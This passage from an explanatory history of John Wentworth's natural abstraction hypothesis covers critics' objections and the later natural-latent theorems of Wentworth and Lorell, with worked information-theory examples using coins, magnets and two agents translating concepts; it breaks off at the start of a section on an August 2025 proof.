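| Redundancy | Repeated redrawing, or a related definition, captures redundancy | Wentworth was less sure of this than of most of the others |
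| Redundancy | Most information is not redundant | Otherwise the criterion would discard very little |
| Redundancy | This is because interactions are local, noisy and chaotic | Collisions between billiard balls amplify tiny errors |

Wentworth's three-part version left out the claim that abstractions should be discrete. Without it, two minds could both keep redundant information about a gear and still have different concepts. One might track the gear's speed ω and temperature T, while the other tracks only ωᵅTᵝ for some exponents. Every patch of the gear reveals this mixture as well as it reveals the speed, so redundancy alone can't explain why nobody uses the mixture. The reviewers allowed for slight differences between minds, as long as neighbouring abstractions don't blend into each other.

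### What the reviewers could prove

Chan wrote a full proof of the telephone theorem for messages that are either discrete or continuous with a probability density. Unlike Wentworth's argument, it also covers steps that lose a little information, using the identity

I(M₀; Mₜ) − I(M₀; Mₜ₊ₖ) = average of D( P(M₀ | Mₜ) ‖ P(M₀ | Mₜ₊ₖ) )

The left side is the information lost over k steps, and the right side is the average divergence between the forecasts that the two messages support. In the earlier two-bit example, the information falls from 1.08 bits after five steps to 1.01 after ten, so the average divergence is only 0.07 bits. Because the total loss is limited, the forecasts must eventually stop changing much.

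Lang proved the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which says what form probabilities take if a small summary exists. His version requires continuous variables, and some technical conditions still needed work. He also extended the theorem to undirected networks, in which linked variables influence each other.

The claims about redundancy had less support. Jenner and colleagues could only sketch an argument that redundant information contains everything that survives in the telephone theorem, and they weren't sure in what sense, if any, the redrawing converges. Wentworth's argument that distant parts become independent relied on the claim that parts which interact only with their neighbours still do so once one takes the redundant information into account. He told the reviewers that his proof of this claim was wrong and that the claim might be false. His proof that redundancy leads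 to the exponential form had also failed, and he now thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the statement was false.

### What the theorems leave out

Even the two proved theorems establish little of the hypothesis itself. Jenner and colleagues pointed out that no theorem showed that different minds learn the same abstractions, that the abstractions are discrete, or that the summaries are small. They rejected the phrase "basically proven" because it had been applied to a claim about the size of the summary. Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited. He had assumed from examples in physics that perfectly preserved information would consist of only a few numbers, and he now thought this was arguably false in general. The definition he developed next, the natural latent, doesn't guarantee a small summary either, so the objection still applies.

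The reviewers' second complaint, similar to the 2019 objection about encrypted summaries, was that the theory measures the amount of information but not how hard it is to use. Two minds could contain the same information and still be unable to understand each other, which would remove most of the benefit for alignment. Wentworth agreed completely and said that representation had been his main subject for the previous month. Natural latents are still defined by probabilities and bits, and the definition doesn't include how much work it takes to extract the information. Another reader added that a claim about what all minds learn needs a theory of learning, including how much data and computation it takes to learn each abstraction.

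The third complaint was that redundancy depends on how one divides the system into parts. Suppose two particles are both about 10 centimetres to the left of a line or both about 10 centimetres to the right, each with an independent error of about 1 centimetre. Either position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But physicists also commonly describe the same pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. In that description, only the centre of mass reveals the side, so redrawing it once given the separation loses that information.

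Wentworth replied that the right division comes from the world, because physical influences are local. He argued that nobody would naturally use a variable that mixes the states of five distant patches of space, and that changing the description inside a single patch would do no harm if the procedure redrew small groups of variables together. One of the reviewers was not convinced, because it is reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, even though every variable then involves distant particles. Many small local changes can also add up to a change that covers the whole system. Wentworth's reply works fairly well for a gear, where the patches are obvious, but less well for a document or an economy. A natural latent also needs a list of parts before anyone can test it, so this objection also still stands.

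A physicist in the comments offered some support for redundancy, drawn from quantum physics. In Wojciech Zurek's theory of quantum Darwinism, certain quantum quantities look objective because their surroundings contain many copies of the information about them, so different observers can check them independently.

### Why the experiments had not happened

Wentworth considered the natural abstraction hypothesis mainly an empirical claim, and had developed the mathematics to test it. In April, September and December of 2021, he expected to run experiments soon. By March 2023, Jenner and colleagues knew of no major experiments. They thought researchers who study the insides of neural networks were already making progress on universality without his theory. For example, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had found earlier that year that networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the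 same order, can still learn different representations.

Wentworth answered that he already had plenty of informal evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis. For the details he hadn't settled, an experimenter couldn't yet tell whether they were measuring the right thing. In the summer of 2022 he had run some simple checks on small networks that read handwritten digits, but they tested information at a distance, not redundancy. He ran experiments when he expected to learn something from them, not to produce an impressive result.

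This is a good reason to delay testing the exact definition, because measuring redundancy in the two-particle example could give either answer, depending on the coordinates. It is a weaker reason to delay testing the rough claim that different minds share concepts, since the experiment by Chughtai and colleagues didn't need a finished theory of abstraction.

Wentworth defended his informal proofs in a similar way. He expected the right theory to work with approximations, didn't yet know how to handle them, and saw no point in polishing proofs in the wrong framework. He also thought that academics spend too much effort making their work hard to attack. The reviewers had already argued that precise statements are easier to refute, since one counterexample is enough. They had also noted that nobody wrote full proofs of the two main theorems for about a year and a half. One reviewer agreed in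 the comments that premature formality can waste effort, but still wanted more precision than Wentworth did.

### How much alignment depends on it

Jenner and colleagues described four ways in which the work might help with alignment. If AI systems share human concepts, designers can use those concepts to say what they want. A theory of abstraction might be necessary to define what it means for an agent to value something like apples or music. It might also help test proposed definitions of terms such as "agency" or "modularity". Finally, researchers might use it to decide what to look for inside a neural network.

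They agreed most strongly with the first. On the second, they compared abstraction to measure theory, which makes probability rigorous, though people can do a great deal of useful probability without it. They doubted the third because "modularity" seems closer to a mathematical concept than to a physical one like "tree", and the existing theory was about physical systems. Wentworth was more hopeful on both points, but said he wouldn't expect the case to be clear to outsiders yet.

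The fourth led to a more technical argument. The reviewers said that researchers usually understand a network's inputs, so they can work out what its internal signals mean by following how the network transforms those inputs. Wentworth replied that a neural network is itself a circuit with known inputs, so if this were enough, nobody would need to study the insides of networks. The method had worked for small circuits, such as those that detect edges in images, but stopped working in later layers. One reviewer accepted this but still wasn't sure how Wentworth would use a theory of abstraction to do better.

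### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, published a rougher review twelve days later. He had once pursued the same idea and had questioned Wentworth about it at length. The hope is that concepts such as "tree" and "window" are the best available to any mind that can't simulate the world perfectly. Soares illustrated this with the problem of predicting one gas particle's velocity after a long time. Anyone who understands the physics can use the average energy to calculate a probability for each velocity, and a much more intelligent observer could do no better without simulating the entire gas almost perfectly.

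Soares's first technical objection was to Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents with a utility function. Suppose an outsider offers a market of two people, Alice and Bob, a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3. Alice refuses. The outsider then offers one in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1, and Bob refuses. Together the two deals would have made each of them $2 richer. Wentworth saw the refusals as typical of markets, but Soares argued that capable traders would find a way to accept. Even if only the first deal were available, Bob could pay Alice $2, leaving both $1 better off. If they couldn't make payments afterwards, they could sign a contract before knowing whom the deals would favour. Wentworth largely accepted the point in conversation. The objection doesn't affect the arithmetic of the earlier example with Ann and Bob, whose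 prices depended on how the wealth was divided, but it suggests that intelligent traders would have reasons to become more like a single agent.

The next objection concerned the theorem about redundancy. Let F(X) be the most general quantity that never changes when someone redraws any single variable. Wentworth claimed that for any infinite sequence of variables and any quantity f(X) with finite entropy,

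I( f(X) ; all variables from the k-th onwards | F(X) ) → 0 as k → ∞

Soares first found a counterexample that repeated the same variable. Wentworth replied that the variables had to be different, so the theorem required infinitely many of them. Soares then found a case where the mutual information of the infinite system was not the limit of the mutual information of larger and larger finite systems, and Wentworth agreed that this could happen. Soares asked what the theorem could then imply about windows, since there are only finitely many of them.

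The theorem works for an infinite row of magnets, where F is the direction of the field. In a finite row, redrawing can turn any arrangement into any other, so no quantity that depends on the magnets is perfectly conserved. The redundant information is zero bits for both 11 and 101 magnets, even though 101 magnets would keep the same majority direction for around 10²³ redraws. It is one bit only when the row is infinite, so the definition misses the most obvious abstraction, the majority direction, in any row that could exist.

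Jenner and colleagues had made a related criticism, that a theory about infinite distances would discard details that matter nearby. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would wipe out information about it long before it reached another galaxy. Wentworth agreed with this criticism too. Natural latents answer it in principle, because they apply to a finite number of parts and allow errors measured in bits.

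Soares also examined the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, distinguishing the unknown parameter θ from G, a summary of what the data reveal about θ. Wentworth had been treating a small θ as if it guaranteed a small G. The theorem assumes that G is small, and Soares thought the result depended mostly on this assumption. He wanted to know why small summaries are so common.

A standard puzzle in statistics shows that θ can be small when G is not. A lighthouse stands a known distance out to sea, at an unknown point along a straight coast, and sends flashes in random directions. Detectors on the shore record where each flash lands. The unknown is a single number, but no smooth summary of fixed size keeps all the information the flashes provide about it. Keeping all of it requires the whole list of positions, although a good estimate of the lighthouse's location loses only a small share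 of the information when the list is long. Wentworth called the difference between a small θ and a small G a "great big gap" in his theorems and thanked Soares for finding it.

Soares thought that Wentworth had good intuitions but oversold his mathematics, which Soares considered suggestive at best. A commenter who often spoke with Wentworth disagreed, saying that Wentworth had always described the work to him as tentative. Wentworth replied that he had spoken with Soares when his own confidence in the results was at a peak. In a later assessment, a co-author of the *Natural Abstractions* review stood by its criticisms and still found Wentworth's writing far too optimistic.

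Soares guessed that any definition loose enough to include windows would also include a huge number of other abstractions. A mind's architecture, training and goals would then determine which of them it learned. Charlie Steiner, another critic, had already suggested there might be too many similar abstractions for them to be useful in alignment, and no theorem from this period rules that out.

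## 2023–2024: natural latents, a test for what can be discarded

Wentworth's 2022 definition of redundant information worked only for systems with infinitely many parts. In December 2023, Wentworth and Lorell published a replacement that works for as few as two parts and allows for errors, which they measure in bits. They call a variable that passes their test a natural latent.

They illustrate the idea with an art project. Alice draws random green and purple lines on a sheet of paper. She copies only the green lines onto a second sheet and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. Someone who has seen Alice's picture and wants to predict Bob's should remember the green lines and forget the rest. Forgetting a green line would lose something the pictures have in common, while remembering one of Alice's purple lines would store a detail that doesn't help predict Bob's picture.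 The green lines are a natural latent over the two pictures because they are exactly what the pictures share.

### The two conditions

Call the two parts of the system X₁ and X₂, and the latent L. The first condition is mediation, which is the conditional independence from the earlier example of two coins from a bag:

I(X₁;X₂ | L) = 0

The left side is the average mutual information that remains between the parts once L is known. It is above zero if L leaves out anything the parts share, so the mediation condition limits how much L can discard.

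The second condition, redundancy, forbids keeping too much. It requires that one can learn L from either part alone, and it comes in two versions. The stochastic version is

I(L;X₂ | X₁) = 0 and I(L;X₁ | X₂) = 0

Someone who has seen one part learns nothing more about L from the other. The deterministic version is stricter:

H(L | X₁) = 0 and H(L | X₂) = 0

Here H(L | X₁) is the average uncertainty about L that remains after seeing X₁. Each part has to determine L completely.

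The two versions differ in how they treat unrelated noise. Suppose L consists of the green lines and the result of a die roll that neither picture depends on. This L passes the stochastic test, since the second picture adds no information about the die to what the first gave. It fails the deterministic test by log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, because nobody can work out the roll from a picture. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a latent that includes the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033.

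A latent that passes the deterministic test always passes the stochastic one. In 2025 the pair took up the harder question of whether a good stochastic latent guarantees a good deterministic one. In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and the quantities on the left are then the latent's three errors.

*A visual guide to natural latents*, from 2026, applies the test to a field of sunflowers and tulips. The parts are a plant's height and the colour of its flower, and the latent is its species. Across the whole field, tall plants tend to be yellow and short ones red. Among the tulips alone, height doesn't help predict colour, so species mediates between the two. Either measurement is also enough to identify the species. The guide adds that species is natural only relative to this data. If somebody painted all the world's tulips blue, the model would have to change.

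The test therefore depends on a probability distribution and a choice of parts. Unlike Wentworth's first criterion, it doesn't depend on a list of queries. The user still has to choose the parts, which the 2023 reviewers had complained about.

### Twenty tosses of one coin

In the earlier bag of coins, half land heads 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. Somebody draws one coin and tosses it twenty times. X₁ is the record of the first ten tosses, X₂ is the record of the last ten, and L is the kind of coin drawn.

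The kind of coin mediates exactly, because anyone who knows it learns nothing about the last ten tosses from the first ten. Redundancy holds only approximately, since ten tosses can point to the wrong kind. After k heads in ten tosses, the odds in favour of "heads-heavy" are 9²ᵏ⁻¹⁰ to 1. Seven heads and three tails give odds of 6,561 to 1, and five of each give even odds.

| Result of ten tosses | Probability | Doubt about the kind | Probability × doubt |
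|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0.0015 | 1 bit | 0.00149 bits |
| 6–4, either way | 0.0113 | 0.095 bits | 0.00107 bits |
| 7–3, either way | 0.0574 | 0.002 bits | 0.00012 bits |
| More one-sided | 0.9298 | less than 0.0001 bits | 0.00001 bits |

The last column adds up to 0.0027 bits, which is both H(L | X₁) and H(L | X₂). The total would be 0.47 bits with one toss in each half, 0.043 with five, and about 0.00001 with twenty.

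Other summaries of the same twenty tosses do worse, for different reasons.

| Latent | Shared information it misses | Doubt about it after the first ten | Doubt about it after the last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 0.995 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Kind of coin | 0 | 0.003 bits | 0.003 bits |
| Whether at least five of the first ten were heads | 0.007 bits | 0 | 0.012 bits |
| Complete record of the first ten | 0 | 0 | 4.69 bits |
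| Number of heads in all twenty | 1.28 bits | 1.85 bits | 1.85 bits |

An empty summary discards too much, while the complete record of the first ten tosses keeps too much. The last row is surprising because the total number of heads, which looks like a good substitute for the kind of coin, mediates worse than no summary at all. Knowing the total creates a new connection between the halves. Someone who knows there were 17 heads in total and sees nine in the first ten tosses can deduce that there were exactly eight in the last ten.

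Wentworth and Lorell make the same point with a die. Anyone who knows the exact frequency of each face and all the rolls but one can work out the missing roll. A natural latent therefore has to stay slightly vague about the data, and they warn that forgetting this tends to cause the subtlest mistakes people make with natural latents.

The example also answers Soares's objection about finite systems. If each of twenty magnets in a row has a 0.9 probability of aligning with a field, the probabilities are exactly the same as for these tosses, so the direction of the field is a natural latent with errors of at most 0.003 bits.

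### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem concerns two latents, L and M. If L mediates between X₁ and X₂, and one can compute M from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, then L determines M.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest picturing L as a pipe that connects the two parts. Anything present in both parts must have gone through the pipe, so L contains it too. The exact proof starts from the fact that the two parts are independent once L is known. M can be computed from either part alone, so M is then independent of itself. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it has just one possible value, so L fixes M.

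When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about M given L is at most the sum of three errors:

H(M | L) ≤ I(X₁;X₂ | L) + H(M | X₁) + H(M | X₂)

To prove this, start by splitting the left side according to whether X₁ would remove the uncertainty:

H(M | L) = H(M | L, X₁) + I(M;X₁ | L)

The first term on the right is at most H(M | X₁), because knowing L as well can't increase the uncertainty. For the second term, note that M and X₂ together tell at least as much about X₁ as M does alone:

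I(M;X₁ | L) ≤ I(X₁;X₂ | L) + I(M;X₁ | L, X₂)

The last term is at most H(M | X₂), since you can't learn more about M than you were uncertain about. Adding the pieces gives the bound. Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem by manipulating causal graphs, while *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an algebraic proof using entropy.

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000. The coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Let M be whether most of the first batch landed heads. The first batch determines M, while someone who sees only the second has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about M, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. By the bound, someone who knows the bias therefore has at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about M.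 Wentworth and Lorell count the larger redundancy error twice, which gives 0.12 bits, and leave the tighter figure as an exercise.

Three properties of natural latents follow from the theorem. Suppose N is a natural latent, so that it both mediates and is redundant.

- N is redundant, so every mediator determines it. Any summary that accounts for everything the parts share must contain N, which makes N the smallest such summary. This property is called minimality.
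- N mediates, so it determines every redundant latent. Anything that one could learn from either part alone is already in N, which makes N the largest such latent. This is maximality.
- If N and N′ are both natural latents in the deterministic sense, each determines the other. They contain the same information, perhaps under different names. This is uniqueness.

Minimality matters most in determining what a model can discard. An agent that has seen X₁ and must later answer unknown questions about X₂ can discard everything except N, but it loses information about X₂ if it discards any part of N. The pair later based their results about translating between two agents on uniqueness.

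The coin example illustrates uniqueness. The kind of coin and whether at least five of the first ten flips were heads are both approximate natural latents. By the theorem, someone who knows one has at most 0.012 bits of uncertainty about the other. The actual uncertainty is 0.010 bits in both directions.

### What goes wrong when latents can be noisy

The original posts used the stochastic version, for which the theorem needs an extra condition. Suppose X₁, X₂ and L are independent fair coins. L counts as a mediator because X₁ and X₂ are independent given L. Let M record whether L matches X₁. M passes the stochastic redundancy test because X₁ and X₂ reveal nothing about M, either separately or together. But anyone who knows both L and M can work out X₁, so M contains information about the system that isn't in L, and the theorem fails without the extra condition.

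Wentworth and Lorell rule this out in a March 2025 draft by requiring that L and M be related only through X₁ and X₂. A fresh copy of M, drawn from its probabilities given X₁ and X₂ using new random bits, always meets this requirement. It has the same relation to the two parts as the original but no hidden link to L. The conclusion is also weaker, because two stochastic natural latents must contain the same information about the system, but each may have its own noise.

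*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a July 2024 post, avoids the problem by assuming that each part nearly determines the latent. Under this assumption, M in the coin example fails the test by a full bit. The proofs are shorter and the error bounds tighter, but the approach drops the method of drawing fresh copies.

### Systems with no natural latent

Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. The simplest case is the same coin from the bag, tossed only once in each half. The two tosses can land in any combination. If a latent can be computed with certainty from either toss alone, then changing one toss can't change the latent, because the other toss still determines it. The latent must therefore be constant, and a constant captures none of the 0.32 bits that the tosses share.

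Allowing errors doesn't help much. The kind of coin mediates between the two tosses, but seeing one toss leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the kind. The result of the first toss also mediates, but seeing the second toss leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the first. Wentworth and Lorell explain that two tosses don't provide enough data to identify the coin.

An exact natural latent exists only if the parts satisfy an equation f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1 and are independent given the value of the two sides. The equation is a deterministic constraint, as in the telephone theorem, but here it describes information that two parts share completely.

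A little noise can break an exact constraint. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives the example of two copies of a fair bit, which share one bit of information. If one copy has a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by a random bit, the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits. But all four combinations of values are now possible, so the shared information that one can compute with certainty from either copy alone falls from one bit to zero.

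The post connects natural latents with two quantities that information theorists defined in the 1970s. Gács and Körner measured the largest variable that one can compute from either part with certainty. Wyner measured the simplest variable that mediates exactly, counting how many bits it reveals about the parts. The first is never larger than the mutual information, and the second is never smaller:

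Gács–Körner ≤ I(X₁;X₂) ≤ Wyner

For the two single tosses, the three numbers are 0, 0.32 and 0.74. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. In *Applications of Common Entropy for Causal Inference*, Kocaoglu, Shakkottai and colleagues study how to find the mediator with the lowest entropy, a problem closely related to Wyner's.

The gaps between these numbers put a limit on how small the errors of a natural latent can be. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) derives an identity that holds for any latent over any two parts:

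I(L;X₂ | X₁) + I(L;X₁ | X₂) = I(L;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂ | L)

The left side is the sum of the two stochastic redundancy errors. The right side is the information L carries about the parts, minus the information the parts share, plus the information they still share once L is known. If L mediates exactly, the last term is zero and the first term is at least Wyner's quantity, which is its smallest possible value. For single tosses, the two redundancy errors of such a latent must therefore add up to at least 0.74 − 0.32 = 0.42 bits.

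The same post works out the limits for two quantities that follow a joint normal distribution, such as the readings of two slightly noisy thermometers in one room. If their correlation is ρ, a latent that mediates exactly has a redundancy error of at least

½ log₂(1 + ρ)

bits for one of the readings. At a correlation of 0.9 this is 0.46 bits, and it approaches half a bit as the thermometers come to agree almost perfectly. Only when they agree exactly does it drop to zero. Accepting some mediation error allows a better balance, but for highly correlated readings the largest of the three errors can't go below about a fifth of a bit.

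This affects Wentworth and Lorell's standard example, the unknown bias of a die or coin. If the bias can take any value in a range, doubling the number of tosses adds about half a bit of information about it, whether the first batch was a thousand tosses or a million. Collecting more data therefore never makes the exact bias redundant. In Carol's case, half a bit is small compared with the roughly 4.4 bits from a thousand tosses. The problem doesn't arise with the two kinds of coin in the bag, because no coin has a bias between 0.1 and 0.9.

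Wentworth and Lorell usually add that the bias is a natural latent "to reasonable precision", which suggests rounding it. Rounding it to above or below one half gives a value that is easy to tell from either batch, but that value misses most of what Carol's two batches share, because it doesn't distinguish a bias of 0.6 from 0.9. A rounded bias can be close to a natural latent only if the user accepts some error on both conditions.

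### Choosing among many parts

With more than two parts, a latent can be strongly or weakly redundant. It is strongly redundant if you can learn it from any single part, as you can learn a gear's speed from any patch of its metal. It is weakly redundant if you can still learn it after removing any single part. A coin's bias is only weakly redundant over 1,000 individual tosses, since 999 tosses give a good estimate and one toss doesn't.

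The original theorem for many parts used weak redundancy, but its error bound grows with the number of parts. Wentworth and Lorell usually solve this by combining the parts into two or three large groups and using strong redundancy. For example, the first 500 tosses of a coin and the last 500 each give a good estimate of its bias. A concept like "dog" also requires grouping. A single dog is a poor guide to dogs in general because it may have three legs, but two random groups of a thousand dogs each will have nearly the same average anatomy.

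Grouping doesn't work for everything. No single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so strong redundancy over atoms fails. Weak redundancy is too lenient, because one can remove far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. The natural condition would lie between the two, perhaps that most small random samples of atoms are enough to identify the animal. The obvious way to state this formally fails, because one can scramble information so that any 2 per cent of the parts reveal it but no single part reveals anything.

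### Finding a natural latent by resampling once

In the examples so far, somebody guessed the latent and then tested it. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, from June 2024, gives a way to construct one from the probabilities alone. For each part Xᵢ, draw a new value Xᵢ′ from the probabilities it has given all the other parts. The latent is the complete set of new values,

X′ = (X₁′, …, Xₙ′)

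Unlike the endless redrawing of the 2022 definition, this method redraws each part only once, using the original values of the others.

We toss the coin from the bag in three batches of ten. To redraw the first batch, we use the other twenty tosses to calculate the probability of each kind of coin, draw a kind at random using those probabilities, and toss a coin of that kind ten times. The kind will be wrong only about once in 200,000 times, so the new batch almost always preserves the kind of coin and replaces everything else with fresh noise. We redraw the second and third batches the same way. The thirty new tosses then contain almost no information about the original thirty except the kind of coin, and they form a stochastic natural latent.

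The post proves that X′ is competitively optimal, meaning that its errors are at most a weighted sum of the best natural latent's mediation and redundancy errors, with weights of 9 and 7. The proof requires at least three parts and strong redundancy. If X′ has large errors, no latent with very small errors exists. The method can therefore prove that a system has no good natural latent, which testing individual guesses cannot do.

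A check of the result used a normally distributed hidden quantity and 24 measurements of it, each with random noise half as large as the quantity's spread.

| Error | Hidden quantity | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 bits |
| Strong redundancy, for one measurement | 2.139 bits | 2.131 bits |
| Weak redundancy | 0.030 bits | 0.030 bits |

X′ did about as well as the quantity that generated the data, and much better than the guarantee requires. The guarantee is loose because it excludes only latents whose weighted errors add up to less than 2.13 bits. If a latent's two errors were equal, they could be as small as 0.13 bits each. The authors called the weights "unaesthetic" and expected someone to improve them.

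When a reader asked how the method might apply to Llama, a large language model, the reply was that researchers would more likely find an internal signal by other means and then check whether it meets the two conditions. How best to check them in such a model was still an open question.

### Tiny mixtures

All the theorems so far use a single probability distribution, so they apply to two agents' latents only if the agents make the same predictions. In June 2024 the pair published *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, which shows by counterexample that agents with nearly the same predictions may not have nearly the same natural latents.

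A channel carries a message of one million random bits. X₁ is the message sent and X₂ is the message received. If the channel works, X₂ is identical to X₁. If it is broken, X₂ is a million random bits unrelated to X₁. Alice gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, that the channel is broken, and Bob gives the same probability that it works.

For Alice, the whole message is a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and the received copy determines the sent one except when the channel is broken, so the redundancy error is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000, or a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the empty latent is natural. It is trivially redundant, and it leaves out only about a billionth of a bit of shared information. Alice's million-bit latent and Bob's empty one both pass the test almost perfectly.

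The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. A longer message and smaller probabilities can make both latents arbitrarily accurate while the difference between them grows exponentially relative to the divergence. So a small KL divergence between two agents' predictions does not in general imply a small difference between their natural latents.

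How much this matters is debatable. Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it represents odds of a quadrillion to one, and Alice and Bob expect very different things to happen. Several readers thought that Alice's and Bob's concepts ought to differ. One pointed out that a short scientific paper can report an experiment so decisive that researchers change their whole picture of a system. Another thought the theory should predict sudden changes like this, as when a material changes phase. *Minimal motivation of natural latents*, written later that year, calls tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole, but notes that two such agents could in principle settle their differences by experiment. For Alice and Bob, the experiment would require sending only one message.

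The post on tiny mixtures considers three remedies. One is to measure the difference between predictions without KL divergence, though its authors wanted to keep that measure because it connects the theory to thermodynamics. Another is to assume that both agents are looking for latents of one true distribution. The third is to accept only latents that remain natural when an agent's beliefs change, and resampling seems to produce such latents. Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent would imply about the messages. An addition from July 2024 proves a general bound of this kind, but describes it as mediocre because it grows with the number of parts.

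In this example, a single latent can also serve both agents. Let L be the message itself if the sent and received versions match, and the word "broken" if they don't. Alice expects L to be the message and Bob expects it to be "broken", both with near certainty, so its errors are negligible for each of them. An agent that thought the channel equally likely to work or be broken could also use L, but with a redundancy error of one bit, because a single copy of the message doesn't show whether the channel works. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (August 2024) supports a more general version of this approach, in which a latent that is robustly natural over a mixture of distributions is also natural over each distribution in it. But to find such a latent, an agent has to include the other agent's hypothesis in the mixture.

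## 2025–2026: translating between two minds, and a proof that failed

If two agents make exactly the same predictions, a tiny mixture can't make their natural latents diverge. But they may get those predictions from very different models. Suppose Alice and Bob both forecast twenty tosses of a coin from the bag. Alice thinks in terms of two kinds of coin. Bob, who has never thought about kinds, remembers how often each sequence of ten tosses has come up and which sequences tend to follow it. If both have seen enough coins, they agree on the probability of every sequence of twenty tosses, so more tosses won't show which of them has the right concepts.

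Two theories can agree on everything observable and still describe the world in different terms, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Yet in practice people translate between their concepts all the time. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so it must have narrowed down the possible meanings before it heard the word. In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions that guarantee translation, so that Alice can be sure her concepts are also somewhere in Bob's model.

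### When Bob can work out Alice's concept

Alice has a latent Λ_A and Bob has a latent Λ_B. The theorem makes three assumptions about them:

- Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else.
- They agree on where X₁ ends and X₂ begins.
- Each latent mediates, so that it accounts for everything the two parts have in common.

If Alice's latent is also redundant, which makes it a natural latent, then

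H(Λ_A | Λ_B) = 0

for every latent Bob could have. Anyone who knows the state of Bob's latent can work out the state of Alice's. This follows directly from the earlier theorem that a mediator determines anything redundant.

The guarantee still holds approximately when there are small errors. Seeing either half of the twenty tosses leaves only 0.0027 bits of uncertainty about the kind of coin, so any exact mediator Bob uses leaves at most 0.0054 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent.

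Translation may work in only one direction. If Bob's latent is the complete record of the first ten tosses, he can almost always tell which kind of coin Alice has in mind, but she can't reconstruct his record from the kind of coin. Translation is guaranteed both ways only if both latents are natural.

Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to scientific theories. An astronomer can calculate Jupiter's mass to several digits from the motion of its moons in either of two years. Suppose a later theory makes the same predictions for both years, and its latents explain everything the two sets of observations have in common. Then those latents must determine Jupiter's mass to about that precision, even if the theory has no word for mass. A scientist who wants a concept to carry over into later theories can therefore check whether separate bodies of data each reveal it.

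### Why nothing weaker is enough

The paper also proves the converse. If Alice's latent mediates, and she can guarantee that every latent that Bob might use determines hers, then her latent must be natural.

In the two-line proof, Bob can use the raw data X₁ as his latent, because once X₁ is known, seeing it again reveals nothing more about X₂. Alice's guarantee therefore requires X₁ alone to determine her latent. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine her latent too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

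Suppose Alice ignores this and uses the complete record of the first ten tosses as her latent. That latent mediates perfectly, but if Bob's latent is the record of the last ten tosses, he has 4.69 bits of uncertainty about hers, and the translation fails.

The converse holds only because Bob may use any mediator, however wasteful. A mind with limited memory would rarely use a complete recording as a concept. If Bob could use only compact latents, a weaker condition might be enough to give Alice her guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by stating the result for the case with no further constraints.

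The assumptions are also hard to meet. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* had shown that two agents with slightly different predictions may have very different natural latents. The agents must also divide the world into the same parts. If Bob's latent leaves half a bit of the connection between X₁ and X₂ unexplained, it may also lack half a bit of the information needed to determine Alice's concept.

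Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. Alice and Bob still have to find which of Bob's latents corresponds to which of Alice's words, and the theorem doesn't bound how much computation that takes.

### Noisy concepts and exact ones

Wentworth and Lorell's March 2025 draft used the stochastic definition, so its guarantee for Alice was weaker than that of the September paper, which used the deterministic definition. In the draft, Bob could reproduce all the information Alice's latent contained about the data, but not the latent's noise.

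The stricter definition gives a better guarantee, but it might apply to fewer systems. A reader of one of the pair's posts explained the difference using the example of a cold bathroom. The temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person there has goose pimples. Once someone knows the temperature, looking at the mirror adds almost nothing to what they know about the skin. If the mirror alone also gives almost as much information about the temperature as the mirror and the skin together, the temperature is an approximate stochastic natural latent. It isn't a deterministic one, because nobody can work out the exact temperature from a foggy mirror.

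There may still be a deterministic latent in the bathroom, such as whether the temperature is in the range where mirrors fog. This works only if people get goose pimples in about the same range. Wentworth and Lorell suspected that whenever a system has a good stochastic natural latent, it also has a deterministic one that is nearly as good. On 21 April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

If the stochastic latent is exact, the claim is easy to prove. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each take a value from 1 to 4. Either both are in {1, 2} or both are in {3, 4}, and within each of these blocks every combination is equally likely. Each variable alone determines the block, and the variables are independent given the block, so the block is an exact deterministic natural latent. Every exact stochastic latent requires a block structure like this one, and can differ from the block label only by added noise.

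Real systems blur the edges of the blocks, and it isn't obvious how much worse the best deterministic label then becomes.

The answer mattered for applications. Researchers can test a dataset for stochastic natural latents fairly easily, by looking for three variables that each mediate between the other two. A proof would show that for every such triple, there is a concept that each of the three variables nearly determines.

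### The proof of August 2025

Four months after announcing the bounty, the pair closed it with their own two-step proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). The symbol ∃ means "there exists".

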